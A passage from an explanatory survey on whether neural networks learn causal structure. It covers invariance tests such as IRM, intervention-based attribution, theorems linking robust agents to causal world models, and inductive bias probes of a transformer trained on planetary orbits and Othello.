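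Another weakness of IRMv1 is that its penalty can be zero for a rule that is not invariant. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the coloured digits to two inputs, shape and colour. Both inputs and the label were either 1 or −1. Shape disagreed with the label 10% of the time. Colour disagreed 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% in the test environment. They calculated the best predictors exactly, assuming unlimited data. In the test environment, half the mean squared error was 0.18 for the original form of IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the simplified form that IRMv1 approximates.

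The outputs of this last predictor show what went wrong. When the shape is 1, they compare with the average label as follows:

| | Output | Average label, first training environment | Average label, second training environment | Average label, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with shape | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Colour disagrees with shape | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

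In both training environments, the output is a little too high when colour and shape agree and too low when they disagree. These errors cancel in the penalty. Comparing calibration separately at each output would reveal the problem, because an output of 0.29 goes with an average label of 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other. All three predictors make the same yes-or-no decisions in this example, so the errors affect only their confidence.

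### Hidden causes and changed mechanisms

Hidden common causes can make the test reject a genuine cause. Suppose that sunshine raises the outdoor temperature and also heats the shed through a window, but nobody records it. Let

X₁ = W + H and Y = X₁ + H + N,

where H is the effect of sunshine and W is the rest of the weather. If W and H both have variance 1, a regression of Y on X₁ gives a slope of 1.5, because it credits the outdoor temperature with some of the heat from the window. In a place where W has variance 3, the slope is 1.25. The outdoor temperature therefore fails the test, although it is a direct cause.

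Peters and colleagues suggest a weaker test for such cases, which is to look for any number γ, not just the regression slope, for which Y − γX₁ has the same distribution in every environment. Here only the true effect, γ = 1, passes, because subtracting X₁ from Y leaves H + N. The test requires the amount of sunshine to have the same distribution in every environment. It also takes much more computation, because there is no simple formula for γ. Testers can no longer require the residuals to be uncorrelated with the input, since H affects both.

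An environment that acts directly on the outcome is more dangerous, because the procedure may then identify a false cause. Suppose the weather differs between two sheds, someone has turned on a heater in one of them, and the thermometers have no error. Outdoor temperature alone fails the test because the heated shed is warmer than the outdoor temperature predicts. The thermometer reading equals the shed temperature in both places, so every set of predictors that contains the reading passes. The procedure therefore wrongly identifies the reading as a cause of the shed's temperature.

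For cases where such interference is rare, Peters and colleagues propose accepting a set that is invariant in all but a few environments. With ten sheds and one heater, the outdoor temperature would pass the invariance test again, and the procedure would no longer select the reading. But this requires knowing roughly how many environments to allow as exceptions. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) still describes the approach as assuming no intervention on the outcome.

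### Missed causes and false alarms

Even when all the assumptions hold, the tests often miss causes. Heinze-Deml and colleagues scored their simulations by dividing the number of inputs in both the set a method named and the set of true causes by the number in either set, so a perfect answer scores 1. Most methods averaged about 0.4, and for an outcome with three direct causes the score was at most about 0.1. For one outcome, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 5,000 made the results worse, because the fitted models were slightly wrong and with more data the tests detected these errors and rejected the true causes.

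Patel (2026) found in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that two natural designs for an invariance test were badly miscalibrated, and that even the best design rejected true invariances too often. A network may therefore fail such a test even though its prediction rule is invariant across environments.

Patel also proves that, if the environments are varied enough and the test makes no errors, the sets of inputs that pass are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and none of the outcome's direct or indirect effects. The direct causes are the smallest such set, but larger ones can include inputs that are not causes. For example, air pressure and a barometer reading together predict storms equally well everywhere, even where the barometer is broken, because the pressure makes the reading redundant.

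How much data this takes depends on how different the environments are. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this difference with a number γ (unrelated to the one above). For one kind of change between environments, the number of examples needed per environment is inversely proportional to γ² and to the number of environments. If the environments are half as different, each needs four times as many examples.

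They also describe problems where an exhaustive search could find the invariant features from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm could, under a standard type of assumption about computational difficulty. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) cites a proof that finding an exactly invariant rule is NP-hard. These results are about searching for a rule, and checking a finished network is much easier because there is only one rule to compare across environments.

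### Results on larger datasets

The strongest practical evidence against special training methods comes from DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets that each contain several environments. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used it to compare nine algorithms, with three ways of choosing their settings. Carefully tuned ordinary training on the pooled data matched the best results on all seven datasets.

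They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. IRM, for example, used a penalty weight λ of about 91,257 on the coloured digits, a value its theory gives no reason to choose. According to *Fishr* (2021), this and the other settings came from a random search over 50 trials.

DomainBed measures accuracy in new environments, not whether a network uses causes, so a spurious feature that remains useful there also raises the score. Its results are therefore good evidence that the special methods did not improve accuracy on these datasets, but weaker evidence about what the networks had learned.

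Recent studies still depend heavily on how researchers choose the environments. In simulations for *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026), more environments made it easier to distinguish causes from spurious features, but the researchers generated those environments themselves, keeping the outcome's mechanism fixed while changing how the inputs arose. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies IRM to text, also using environments built to vary the strength of the spurious correlations. Outside such experiments, engineers often do not know which features are spurious, so they cannot be sure that their environments vary them. If they suspect a feature, they can change it directly and see whether the network's output changes.

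## What do interventions on a network's inputs reveal?

Testers who can run a network can change one input, hold the others fixed and see whether the output changes. This shows directly what the output depends on, so they don't have to wait for an environment in which a spurious correlation happens to change. The result only describes the network, so testers still have to compare it with what they know about the world.

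### The average effect of one input

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, measure the effect of an input in three steps:

1. Set the input to a value α in every example, leave the other inputs as they are, and average the network's outputs. This gives E[output | do(xᵢ = α)].
2. Repeat this for values across the input's whole range. The average of the results is the baseline.
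3. Subtract the baseline from each result and plot the difference against α.

The height of the curve at α is the average causal effect of setting the input to α. If the curve is flat, the input has no effect on average.

In the shed example, the average temperature is 10 degrees both outdoors and inside. The non-causal predictor averages the outdoor temperature and the thermometer reading. If we set the reading to α, this predictor's average output is 5 + α/2, so its curve has a slope of 1/2. The causal predictor's curve is flat, which is correct because the thermometer does not warm the shed. This test reveals a fault that neither the Lipschitz constant nor a comparison of sheds with different weather revealed.

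Running the network on every example for every α is slow, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues use an approximation. They calculate the output at the average input μ and add a correction for curvature:

E[f | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½·Σⱼₖ Hⱼₖ·Cov(xⱼ, xₖ).

Here μ has α in place of the average of xᵢ, H contains the second derivatives of f at μ, and the covariances that involve xᵢ are zero because xᵢ is fixed. The approximation needs a smooth network. If all the hidden units are ReLUs and the output is linear, the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the formula returns f(μ). For example, two ReLUs can compute |x|. If x is equally likely to be 3 or −1, the average of |x| is 2, but the formula gives 1.

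Even an exact average can hide how much one input's effect depends on another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues discuss the function a·b, starting from a = b = 2. When the inputs move to 3 and 5, a method called integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a straight line, attributes about 3.5 of the change to a. When they move to 3 and 100, it attributes about 51 to a. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this misleading, because a has changed by the same amount both times. But raising a by 1 does change the product more when b is 100. An average over all values of b measures a's effect across the population, not in a particular case.

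In extreme cases, averaging hides an input's effect completely. The parity networks of He and colleagues compute whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any digit reverses the right answer, but if the digits are random, setting one to 0 or 1 leaves the average answer at one half. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) also warns that average effects do not fully reveal causal structure. It is safer to look at the changes in individual cases before averaging them.

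### Comparing the curve with a known effect

Experts rarely know the exact effect of an input on the outcome, but they often know something about its shape, for example that it is zero, that it never decreases as the input increases, or that it is U-shaped, as with some drug doses. CREDO, a method by Kancheti and colleagues, uses this knowledge in training. It adds a penalty when the slope of the network's output with respect to an input differs from the slope of the known effect by more than a small tolerance.

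One experiment used data generated by a published statistical model of grape growing, so the true effects were known. The network had to predict whether a vineyard's yield would be above average. Acidity affects the yield directly. Potassium and polyphenols affect it only through other inputs, so their curves should be flat when those inputs stay fixed. The table gives the root mean squared difference between the network's curve and the true one.

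| | Ordinary training | CREDO |
|---|---|---|
| Acidity | 0.600 | 0.064 |
| Potassium | 0.216 | 0.000 |
| Polyphenols | 0.273 | 0.000 |
| Test accuracy | 82.95% | 82.60% |

Choosing by accuracy would have meant picking the network with the wrong effects, though the difference in accuracy is tiny. The ordinary network's curve for acidity had nearly the right shape, with a correlation of 0.997 with the true curve, but its size was wrong. Checking only the direction of the effect would have missed this error.

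The right curve is harder to identify with real data. Kancheti and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a car gets more miles per gallon than average. It was right 88.05% of the time, but its curve for engine size had a correlation of −0.945 with the falling curve they expected. They count this as an error, and it may be one, but the measurement kept weight and horsepower fixed. The belief that big engines burn more fuel probably comes from cars in which engine size, weight and horsepower increase together. An expert's prior is only useful if it concerns the same kind of effect as the measurement.

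A network trained to match the curve of a known effect will usually match it, so the match is not independent evidence about what else the network has learned. Kancheti and colleagues therefore also added noise to the test inputs. With strong noise, CREDO's accuracy on the cars was 79.74%, against 68.35% for ordinary training. With weak noise, ordinary training was slightly more accurate.

### Inputs that cause one another

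The non-causal predictor responds correctly to warmer weather because the thermometer reading rises along with the outdoor temperature. But if a tester raises only the outdoor temperature in the network's input by 2 degrees, the output rises by 1 degree, so the network seems to underestimate the weather's effect by half.

The direct effect of an input is how much the output changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. The total effect also includes changes in the output that come through other inputs it influences. For the non-causal predictor, the direct effect of the outdoor temperature is 1/2 per degree and the total effect is 1. The total effect matches the real one, so a tester who measured only that would find nothing wrong with this network.

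To measure a total effect, testers need to know how the other inputs would respond. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, build this into the network. They add connections between the inputs, following a known causal graph, and train each connection to predict an input from its causes. They tested the idea on artificial data:

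Z = W/2 + noise, X = −W − Z + noise, Y = X³ + log(Z²) + noise.

W does not appear in the formula for Y, so if a network had learned this formula perfectly, its output would stay the same when a tester changed only its W input. But if W rises from 0.5 to 1 in the world, Z and X change as a result, and Y falls from about −3.2 to −4.8, ignoring noise.

The new network's error for the total effect of W was 0.04. It was 0.08 without the connections leading out of W, and 0.09 for the method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues. For X, which affects Y only directly, the connections made no difference. The advantage is less clear on a standard lung cancer dataset, where the average error was 0.54 ± 0.33 and the best competing method had an error of 0.56. The method also needs a causal graph to start with. For a dataset about cars, Reddy and colleagues drew one from their own knowledge and did a weak check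 of it by asking GPT-3.5 whether each link was right.

### Impossible combinations

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also trained a network on the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of 50 flowers from each of three species. Their curves look sensible, with short, narrow petals favouring the species *setosa* and long, wide ones favouring *virginica*. But the average for a petal length of 1.5 cm, which is typical of *setosa*, includes all the flowers, and two thirds of them keep the petal width of another species. Some of them now have petals 1.5 cm long and 2 cm wide. The data contain no such flower, and training hardly constrains the network's output for one.

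Kancheti and colleagues rule this problem out by assuming that every value of the input can occur with every combination of values the other inputs take. The barometer violates this assumption completely, because a working barometer's reading always equals the pressure. Testers can't vary the reading and the pressure separately without using combinations that never occur while the barometer works. I don't see a general solution, but when inputs are only partly correlated, testers can stay near the data and accept a less precise answer.

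Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept odd combinations of pixel values in images because someone could paint over one patch of a picture without changing the pixels next to it. That is reasonable if the network might receive such images in use.

An unusual combination of inputs may also have more than one correct answer. Suppose the outdoor temperature rises by 2 degrees and the thermometer reading stays the same. If the thermometer is stuck, the shed is 2 degrees warmer. If the thermometer is working, the unchanged reading is evidence that something else has cooled the shed, and the best prediction of the shed's temperature rises by only 1 degree. The network receives the same two numbers in both cases, so a tester has to specify how the change came about before marking its answer wrong.

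### Edited test pairs

Testers can edit real examples, by hand or by program, so that they know the right answer both before and after the edit. The output should stay the same if the edit changes only a spurious feature, and should change to the new right answer if the edit changes a cause. Testers need both kinds of edit, because a network that always gives the same output passes every test that changes only a spurious feature. Gu and colleagues made the second kind of edit when they swapped the image in medical questions.

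Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran a test like this on artificial sequences of numbers, where only the first three numbers in each sequence affect its class. They trained a small recurrent network to 98.94% accuracy, then replaced one of the three numbers at a time with random noise and counted how many of a million predictions changed.

| Number replaced | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| First | 1,956 |
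| Second | 9 |
| Third | 0 |

The network had apparently learned to answer without using the third number. Its accuracy did not show this. Integrated gradients assigned the third number a positive attribution, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues explained by the strong correlations between the inputs.

Even replacing the first number changed only 0.2% of the predictions, perhaps because the numbers carry overlapping information and the network could still recognize the class from the rest. Editing one input at a time is a poor test when inputs overlap like this. For example, if an alarm goes off when either of two sensors detects smoke, disconnecting only one during a fire won't silence it. Testers would have to edit inputs in groups, but even 20 inputs form more than a million possible groups.

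### Is a concept necessary or sufficient?

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, define when a concept, such as the colour red or a stethoscope in a photograph, is necessary or sufficient for a class. A concept is necessary if every input that the network puts in that class has the concept. It is sufficient if the network puts every input with the concept in that class.

To check this, they split the network at a hidden layer, copy the second part and retrain the copy to recognize the concept from the activity in that layer. They then run the original and the copy on a sample of ordinary inputs. Any digit that the network classifies as a zero but the copy does not recognize as red is a counterexample to red being necessary. A score between 0 and 1 allows for a few exceptions. They tested the method on photographs of cats and dogs with captions written on them. In one version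 the caption always named the right animal, and in another it was a random word. They report that their method succeeded in cases where two earlier ones failed.

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili's method only compares outputs on a sample and does not intervene on anything, although their paper uses causal language. If every zero in the sample is red and no other digit is, the method will label red as both necessary and sufficient for the class zero, even for a network that uses only shape. The analysis can show that a network isn't using a concept, as they expect it to, only if the sample includes examples that have the concept but not the class, or the class but not the concept.

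Comparing a network's outputs on original and edited images can show whether it relies on colour. For example, if only the zeros in a dataset are red, a researcher can recolour them green. If the network no longer classifies them as zeros, red is necessary for that classification. The researcher can then recolour the other digits red. If the network now classifies them as zeros, red is sufficient.

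### Reading a causal model from an agent's choices

Each test so far has examined one input or concept. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem about what follows if a system performs well under a very large set of interventions. The system is an agent, which here means anything that makes a decision in order to score well on some measure, called its utility. A classifier that gets a point for each right answer counts as an agent. An agent's regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best possible expected utility.

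The theorem assumes the following:

- The environment consists of variables with finitely many values, and includes all their common causes.
- The tester knows what these variables are and how the utility depends on them.
- The decision does not affect any variable that in turn affects the utility. A weather forecast, for example, does not change the weather.
- No single decision is best in every environment.
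- The agent knows how the environment has changed, and its regret is at most δ after any change from a large set. This set includes setting any variable to a value, shifting it by a fixed amount, and choosing between such interventions at random.

If δ = 0, the agent's choices determine the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the utility. This holds for almost all environments, in the same sense of "almost all" as in the theorem of Xia and colleagues. The exceptions include environments where a variable changes how much an outcome varies but not its average.

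The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent must take into account how the outcome's direct causes affect it, how their own causes affect them, and so on. The proof turns this into a procedure, which we can try on the barometer.

Suppose an agent forecasts either "storm" or "no storm" and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It sees neither the pressure nor the reading, but we tell it what intervention will take place. First we say that somebody will set the air pressure to 970, which makes the chance of a storm 5/6, so the agent forecasts a storm. Next we say that this will happen only with probability q, and that otherwise somebody will prevent any storm. The chance of a storm is now q·5/6. As we lower q, the agent switches to "no storm" at q = 0.6, because below that the chance of a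 storm is less than one half. Even if we didn't know the 5/6 in advance, we could calculate it from the switching point as 0.5/0.6.

When the agent starts with "no storm", we mix in an intervention that forces a storm instead.

| Intervention | Agent's forecast | What we mix in | Switch at q = | Chance of a storm we infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure set to 970 | storm | no storm | 0.600 | 5/6 |
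| Pressure set to 1020 | no storm | storm | 0.500 | 0 |
| Needle set to 970 | no storm | storm | 0.545 | 1/12 |
| Needle set to 1020 | no storm | storm | 0.545 | 1/12 |

The first two rows differ, so pressure affects storms, but the last two are the same, so the needle does not. The agent's forecasts alone are enough to infer this, and also how often pressure is low. When we don't intervene on the pressure or the needle, the agent's switching point again implies a storm rate of 1/12. Since storms occur on 5/6 of low-pressure days and never on other days, one day in ten must have low pressure.

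An agent that had learned only the correlation would forecast a storm if somebody set the needle to 970. It would be right one time in twelve, while the best forecast would be right eleven times in twelve, so its regret would be 5/6. Low regret under interventions therefore rules out this mistake, which observations alone could not reveal.

### How the error grows with regret

Real agents are imperfect. If we know only that an agent's regret is at most δ, it may switch forecasts too early or too late, as long as the two forecasts' expected scores differ by no more than δ. In the first row of the table, this allows any switching point between 0.6·(1 − δ) and 0.6·(1 + δ). The true chance of a storm is 0.83, and we would infer a value between 0.81 and 0.86 with δ = 0.03, or between 0.76 and 0.93 with δ = 0.1.

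Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error grows in proportion to δ for small δ. The procedure misses weak causal links first. For δ = 0.1, the chance we infer when somebody sets the needle could be anything from 0 to 0.17, so we could not tell a needle with no effect from one with a small effect. The procedure leaves out any link it cannot establish, so it misses some real links but adds no false ones.

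They also simulated 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. When they allowed a regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure still found the right causal direction in about 90% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The environments were very small, though.

The theorem's claim that an agent "must have learned" a causal model means only that such a model can be reconstructed from the agent's choices. A huge table listing the best decision for every intervention would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem therefore concerns agreement and dependence, and does not establish whether anything inside the agent corresponds to the mechanism.

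The agent's choices alone also don't show that its regret is low. An agent with false beliefs about barometers switches its choices at certain points too, and the procedure would turn those switch points into a false model. To find out whether the model is true, testers have to compare it with experiments or other knowledge of the world.

### Actions with consequences and agents with many goals

Most agents do affect their environment, as a self-driving car does when it changes the traffic around it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that agents that adapt to such changes must still have learned the causal model. It also identifies conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the whole model and work out the best decisions for other agents in the same environment.

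*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), an earlier and shorter version of this work, describes an algorithm based on the same switching points. The algorithm requires an agent that always chooses optimally and a tester who knows which variables the decision directly affects. It recovers the causes of all the other variables but not the mechanisms of the directly affected ones, which limits its use for testing whether a robot understands what its own actions do.

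In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead consider an agent that has to achieve many different goals in a single environment that it can fully observe. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from any other.

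Under these conditions, the agent's choices determine the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

We can offer an agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70% of the time. For the next 100 pushes, it can aim for the door to open either more than k times or at most k times. A competent robot picks the first goal when k is well below 70 and the second when k is well above 70, so we can infer the probability from the value of k at which it switches.

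For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle 11 steps and at most 0.07 if it can handle 101. Even an agent with only half the best possible success rate reveals P to within 0.1 at 101 steps. Relative to P, the guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error at 101 steps and δ = 0.1 can be almost 0.005, or nearly five times P. An agent can therefore be good at long tasks without knowing how likely a rare accident is. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any such model, even if it always chooses optimally.

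This result is about how the agent's actions change the state as a whole. It does not show which parts of the state cause other parts, so it would not by itself distinguish the pressure from the barometer.

### How many interventions are enough?

Together, these theorems show that tests of inputs and outputs can, in principle, establish that a system has the right causal knowledge. Such tests don't require access to the system's internals, but they require many interventions.

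The proof by Richens and Everitt finds the causes of each variable by setting all the others, in every combination. With n variables that are each 0 or 1, there are n·2^(n−1) combinations. That is 5,120 for 10 variables, which is manageable if the agent is a program that responds quickly, but 16 billion for 30. Each combination also requires a search for the value of q at which the agent switches. Richens and Everitt try random values, and even 10,000 leave a typical error of about 0.005. If the agent switches cleanly, repeatedly halving the interval gets within 0.001 in ten queries.

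Prior knowledge reduces the number of combinations far more than a faster search does. If an expert can name three possible direct causes for each of the 30 variables, 8 combinations per variable are enough, or 240 in all. Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm can also use such knowledge. But nobody has a complete list of the variables for photographs or text.

Testers can also draw interventions at random and check whether the agent makes the best decision each time. If it never fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate, however many variables there are, with the same caveats as for ordinary random tests. Unlike ordinary tests, these include combinations in which causes and spurious features don't occur together as they usually do. The hardest part is finding out what the best decision was. In a game or a reliable simulator, this takes only computing time, but in medicine,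 each intervention whose result is unknown may need its own clinical trial.

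## Has a network that predicts orbits learned the law of gravity?

Planetary motion is a convenient case for comparing tests, because physicists know the mechanism and a computer can generate unlimited data from it. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses by a force between any two bodies,

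F = G·m₁·m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses already predicted the planets' positions very well, but Newton's law also applies to many other problems.

A network that receives a planet's past positions could predict the next one in at least two ways. One uses the force of gravity and needs only two past positions. Suppose the sun is at the origin, in units where G times its mass is 1, and observations are 0.2 units of time apart. The planet was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line at the same speed to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity accelerates it towards the sun by 1/r² = 1, which shifts it 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 in that direction. The prediction is (0.9799, 0.1987), within 0.0002 of the true position on a circular orbit.

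The other method is to fit an ellipse. Every point (x, y) on the orbit satisfies

r = p − A₁x − A₂y,

where p, A₁ and A₂ stay constant along the orbit. Three past positions are enough to find them. The network can then continue along the curve, faster near the sun and slower far from it, without calculating a force.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and his co-workers devised a test of whether a network relies on a given law's state, which for orbits means the relative positions, relative velocities and masses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call it an inductive bias probe. A small dataset never determines the right answers for other inputs, so any learning method has to favour some ways of filling the gaps. This preference is its inductive bias. The probe has four steps:

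1. Make up a small dataset in which the answer depends only on the state.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on it, which means training it further on the new task.
3. Record the copy's answers for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with many datasets and compare the answers for pairs of inputs.

One of their examples is an agent on a line with five positions. It starts at position 1, and at each step it moves left, moves right or stays. The state is its current position. The sequences "right, left, right" and "stay, stay, right" both end at 2, while "right, stay, right" ends at 3. In each made-up dataset, every position gets the label 0 or 1 at random. A network that extrapolates by position should give the same label to the two sequences that end at 2, whatever the dataset.

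Two scores measure this:

- Respecting state is the probability that two inputs with the same state get the same answer.
- Distinguishing state is 1 minus the probability that two inputs with different states get the same answer.

A network that always answers 1 gives the same answer to inputs that share a state, as it should, but it never tells different states apart. Because the labels are random, even a perfect network gives two different states the same answer half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that a perfect network scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.

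With continuous outputs, exact agreement is too strict. In the general version, testers choose which functions of the state are admissible, for example all K-Lipschitz functions, meaning those with a Lipschitz constant of at most K. They then measure how well the answers for one input x predict those for another input x′:

I(x, x′) = −min over h of the average of ℓ(h(m(x)), m(x′)).

Here m is the fine-tuned network, ℓ measures the error, h is a simple conversion from one answer to the other, and the average is over the datasets. In the orbit experiment, h leaves the answer unchanged and ℓ is the squared difference, so I is higher the closer the two answers usually are. The testers also calculate I for an "oracle", a model that receives the true state and fits the best admissible function. If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, its I matches the oracle's.

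The K-Lipschitz condition requires smoothness over the state, not the raw input. On the line, "right, left, right, left" and "stay, stay, stay, stay" differ in every move but end in the same place, so a function that is K-Lipschitz in the position must give them the same output. If we measured distance by the number of different moves, a K-Lipschitz function could give them outputs that differ by as much as 4K. The postulated law supplies the measure of distance, which pixels and text lack.

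### Accurate orbits and meaningless forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, 20 billion tokens in all. Each system had up to ten planets, and the network received their positions at intervals of either a week or six months. On held-out systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999).

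That figure is easier to reach than it looks, because planets move little between observations. Based on the published errors, predicting that each planet stays where it is would give an R² of about 0.998 one step ahead. The network still predicted orbits very well. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of the stay-in-place prediction one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

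For the probe, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the answers were linear functions of the state. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. When given 1% of the true forces for the planets of our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) and F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)).

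Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The values of the two formulas above can never vary by as much as a factor of two, although the planets' masses alone varied by a factor of up to 10,000. The network probably does not calculate nested cosines. A formula search always returns some formula, and one would expect strange ones if the predictions follow no simple pattern. When the oracle predicted the forces from the true states, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

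The comparison with the oracle is not entirely fair, since only the oracle received the masses. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass hardly affects its orbit, just as heavy and light objects fall equally fast, so the network could not infer it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The network could in principle have used these to work out the missing factor.

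Two other results are harder to explain away. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Both bodies then move visibly around their common centre, so both masses can be inferred from their paths. The probe's results were nearly the same, and the formula was F ∝ m₁/e^r. This force falls with distance, as in Newton's law, but it falls exponentially instead of with the square of the distance, and it depends on only one of the masses.

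Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's 450 positions and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the rest. Most results were poor. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to recognize this themselves. The experiment covered only five solar systems and is weak evidence about current models.

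### Boards with the same legal moves

The line and the board game Othello gave similar results. In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8-by-8 board, and a network trained on lists of moves has to predict a legal next move. The state is the board. The transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time in Othello and always legal on the five-position line. Yet on the line it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were high on short lines and fell as the number of positions rose.

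Two different Othello boards can allow the same legal moves, and a network can predict those moves without distinguishing the boards. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 if they had the same legal moves and 0.63 if they did not. All five types of network showed this gap in both games. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

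In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain how this pattern arises in training. Tracking a square that affects the next legal moves improves the current prediction, so training directly rewards it. They found no clear direct effect for other squares. The network still learns these to some extent, because they may matter for later moves and because it uses the same weights at every point in the game. It therefore tracks the whole board, but is less reliable on squares that do not affect the next legal moves.

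The probe's scores are also hard to interpret on their own. Vafa and colleagues compared networks trained to predict moves with untrained ones by fine-tuning both on new tasks, such as deciding which player has more tiles.

| Network for Othello | Respecting state | Distinguishing state | Accuracy on "who has more tiles?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |
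| Recurrent network, untrained | 0.23 | 0.99 | 75.5% |
| Recurrent network, trained on moves | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79.2% |

Training on moves made the transformer worse on the probe but much better at learning a function of the board. Vafa and colleagues combine the two probe scores into a ratio, the first divided by 1 minus the second, and report that networks with better scores do better on three such tasks. They give the correlations between this ratio and accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without their signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives the same sizes, but all three are negative. This is mainly because of the untrained recurrent network, which has by far the highest ratio because it hardly ever gives different boards the same answers. A poor score on the probe is therefore evidence that a network does not extrapolate strictly by state, but it may still have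 learned a lot about the state.

### What cutting space into bins does

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the orbit network had failed and whether a transformer could do better. They first examined how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 times the distance between the Earth and the sun, into 7,000 bins. Each bin was a separate token with its own list of 768 numbers. These numbers were random before training, so neighbouring bins started out no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the range.

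Training only partly repaired this. Liu and colleagues took the network released by Vafa and colleagues and fitted a linear function to predict each bin's coordinate from its 768 numbers. The best fit had an R² of about 0.86, which means a typical error of about 11 Earth–sun distances when all bins count equally. That is more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. A circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud of points on the recovered map.

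Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance if it has no good map of space. They acknowledge that the network might store the map in a nonlinear form. The network's accurate predictions suggest that it had finer information about positions than a linear function could recover.

In small experiments with sine waves, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the amount of training data D. The share of the variation that the map missed was roughly proportional to

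V^1.33/D^1.15.

Halving the number of bins therefore reduced this share by a factor of about 2.5, and doubling the data reduced it by a factor of about 2.2. At 7,000 bins, adding data helped less once there was already a lot of it. But using fewer bins also makes each position less precise.

The bins are also too coarse to show the force clearly. Each is about 0.0143 Earth–sun distances wide, and in a week the sun's pull shifts the Earth about one bin (0.0145) from the straight line through its previous two weekly positions. Calculating this shift takes three positions, and rounding them to bins can cause an error of up to two bins in each coordinate. The last few positions therefore give almost no information about the force, so the network has to use a longer stretch of the orbit, which favors fitting a curve.

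The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors. When a network forecasts many steps, it uses its own predictions as inputs, so small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the best amount of noise, networks with continuous inputs were more accurate than those with the best number of bins, whatever the amount of training data. Without noise, they could be less accurate than the binned networks when there was a lot of data, as in the original study.

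### Ellipses or forces

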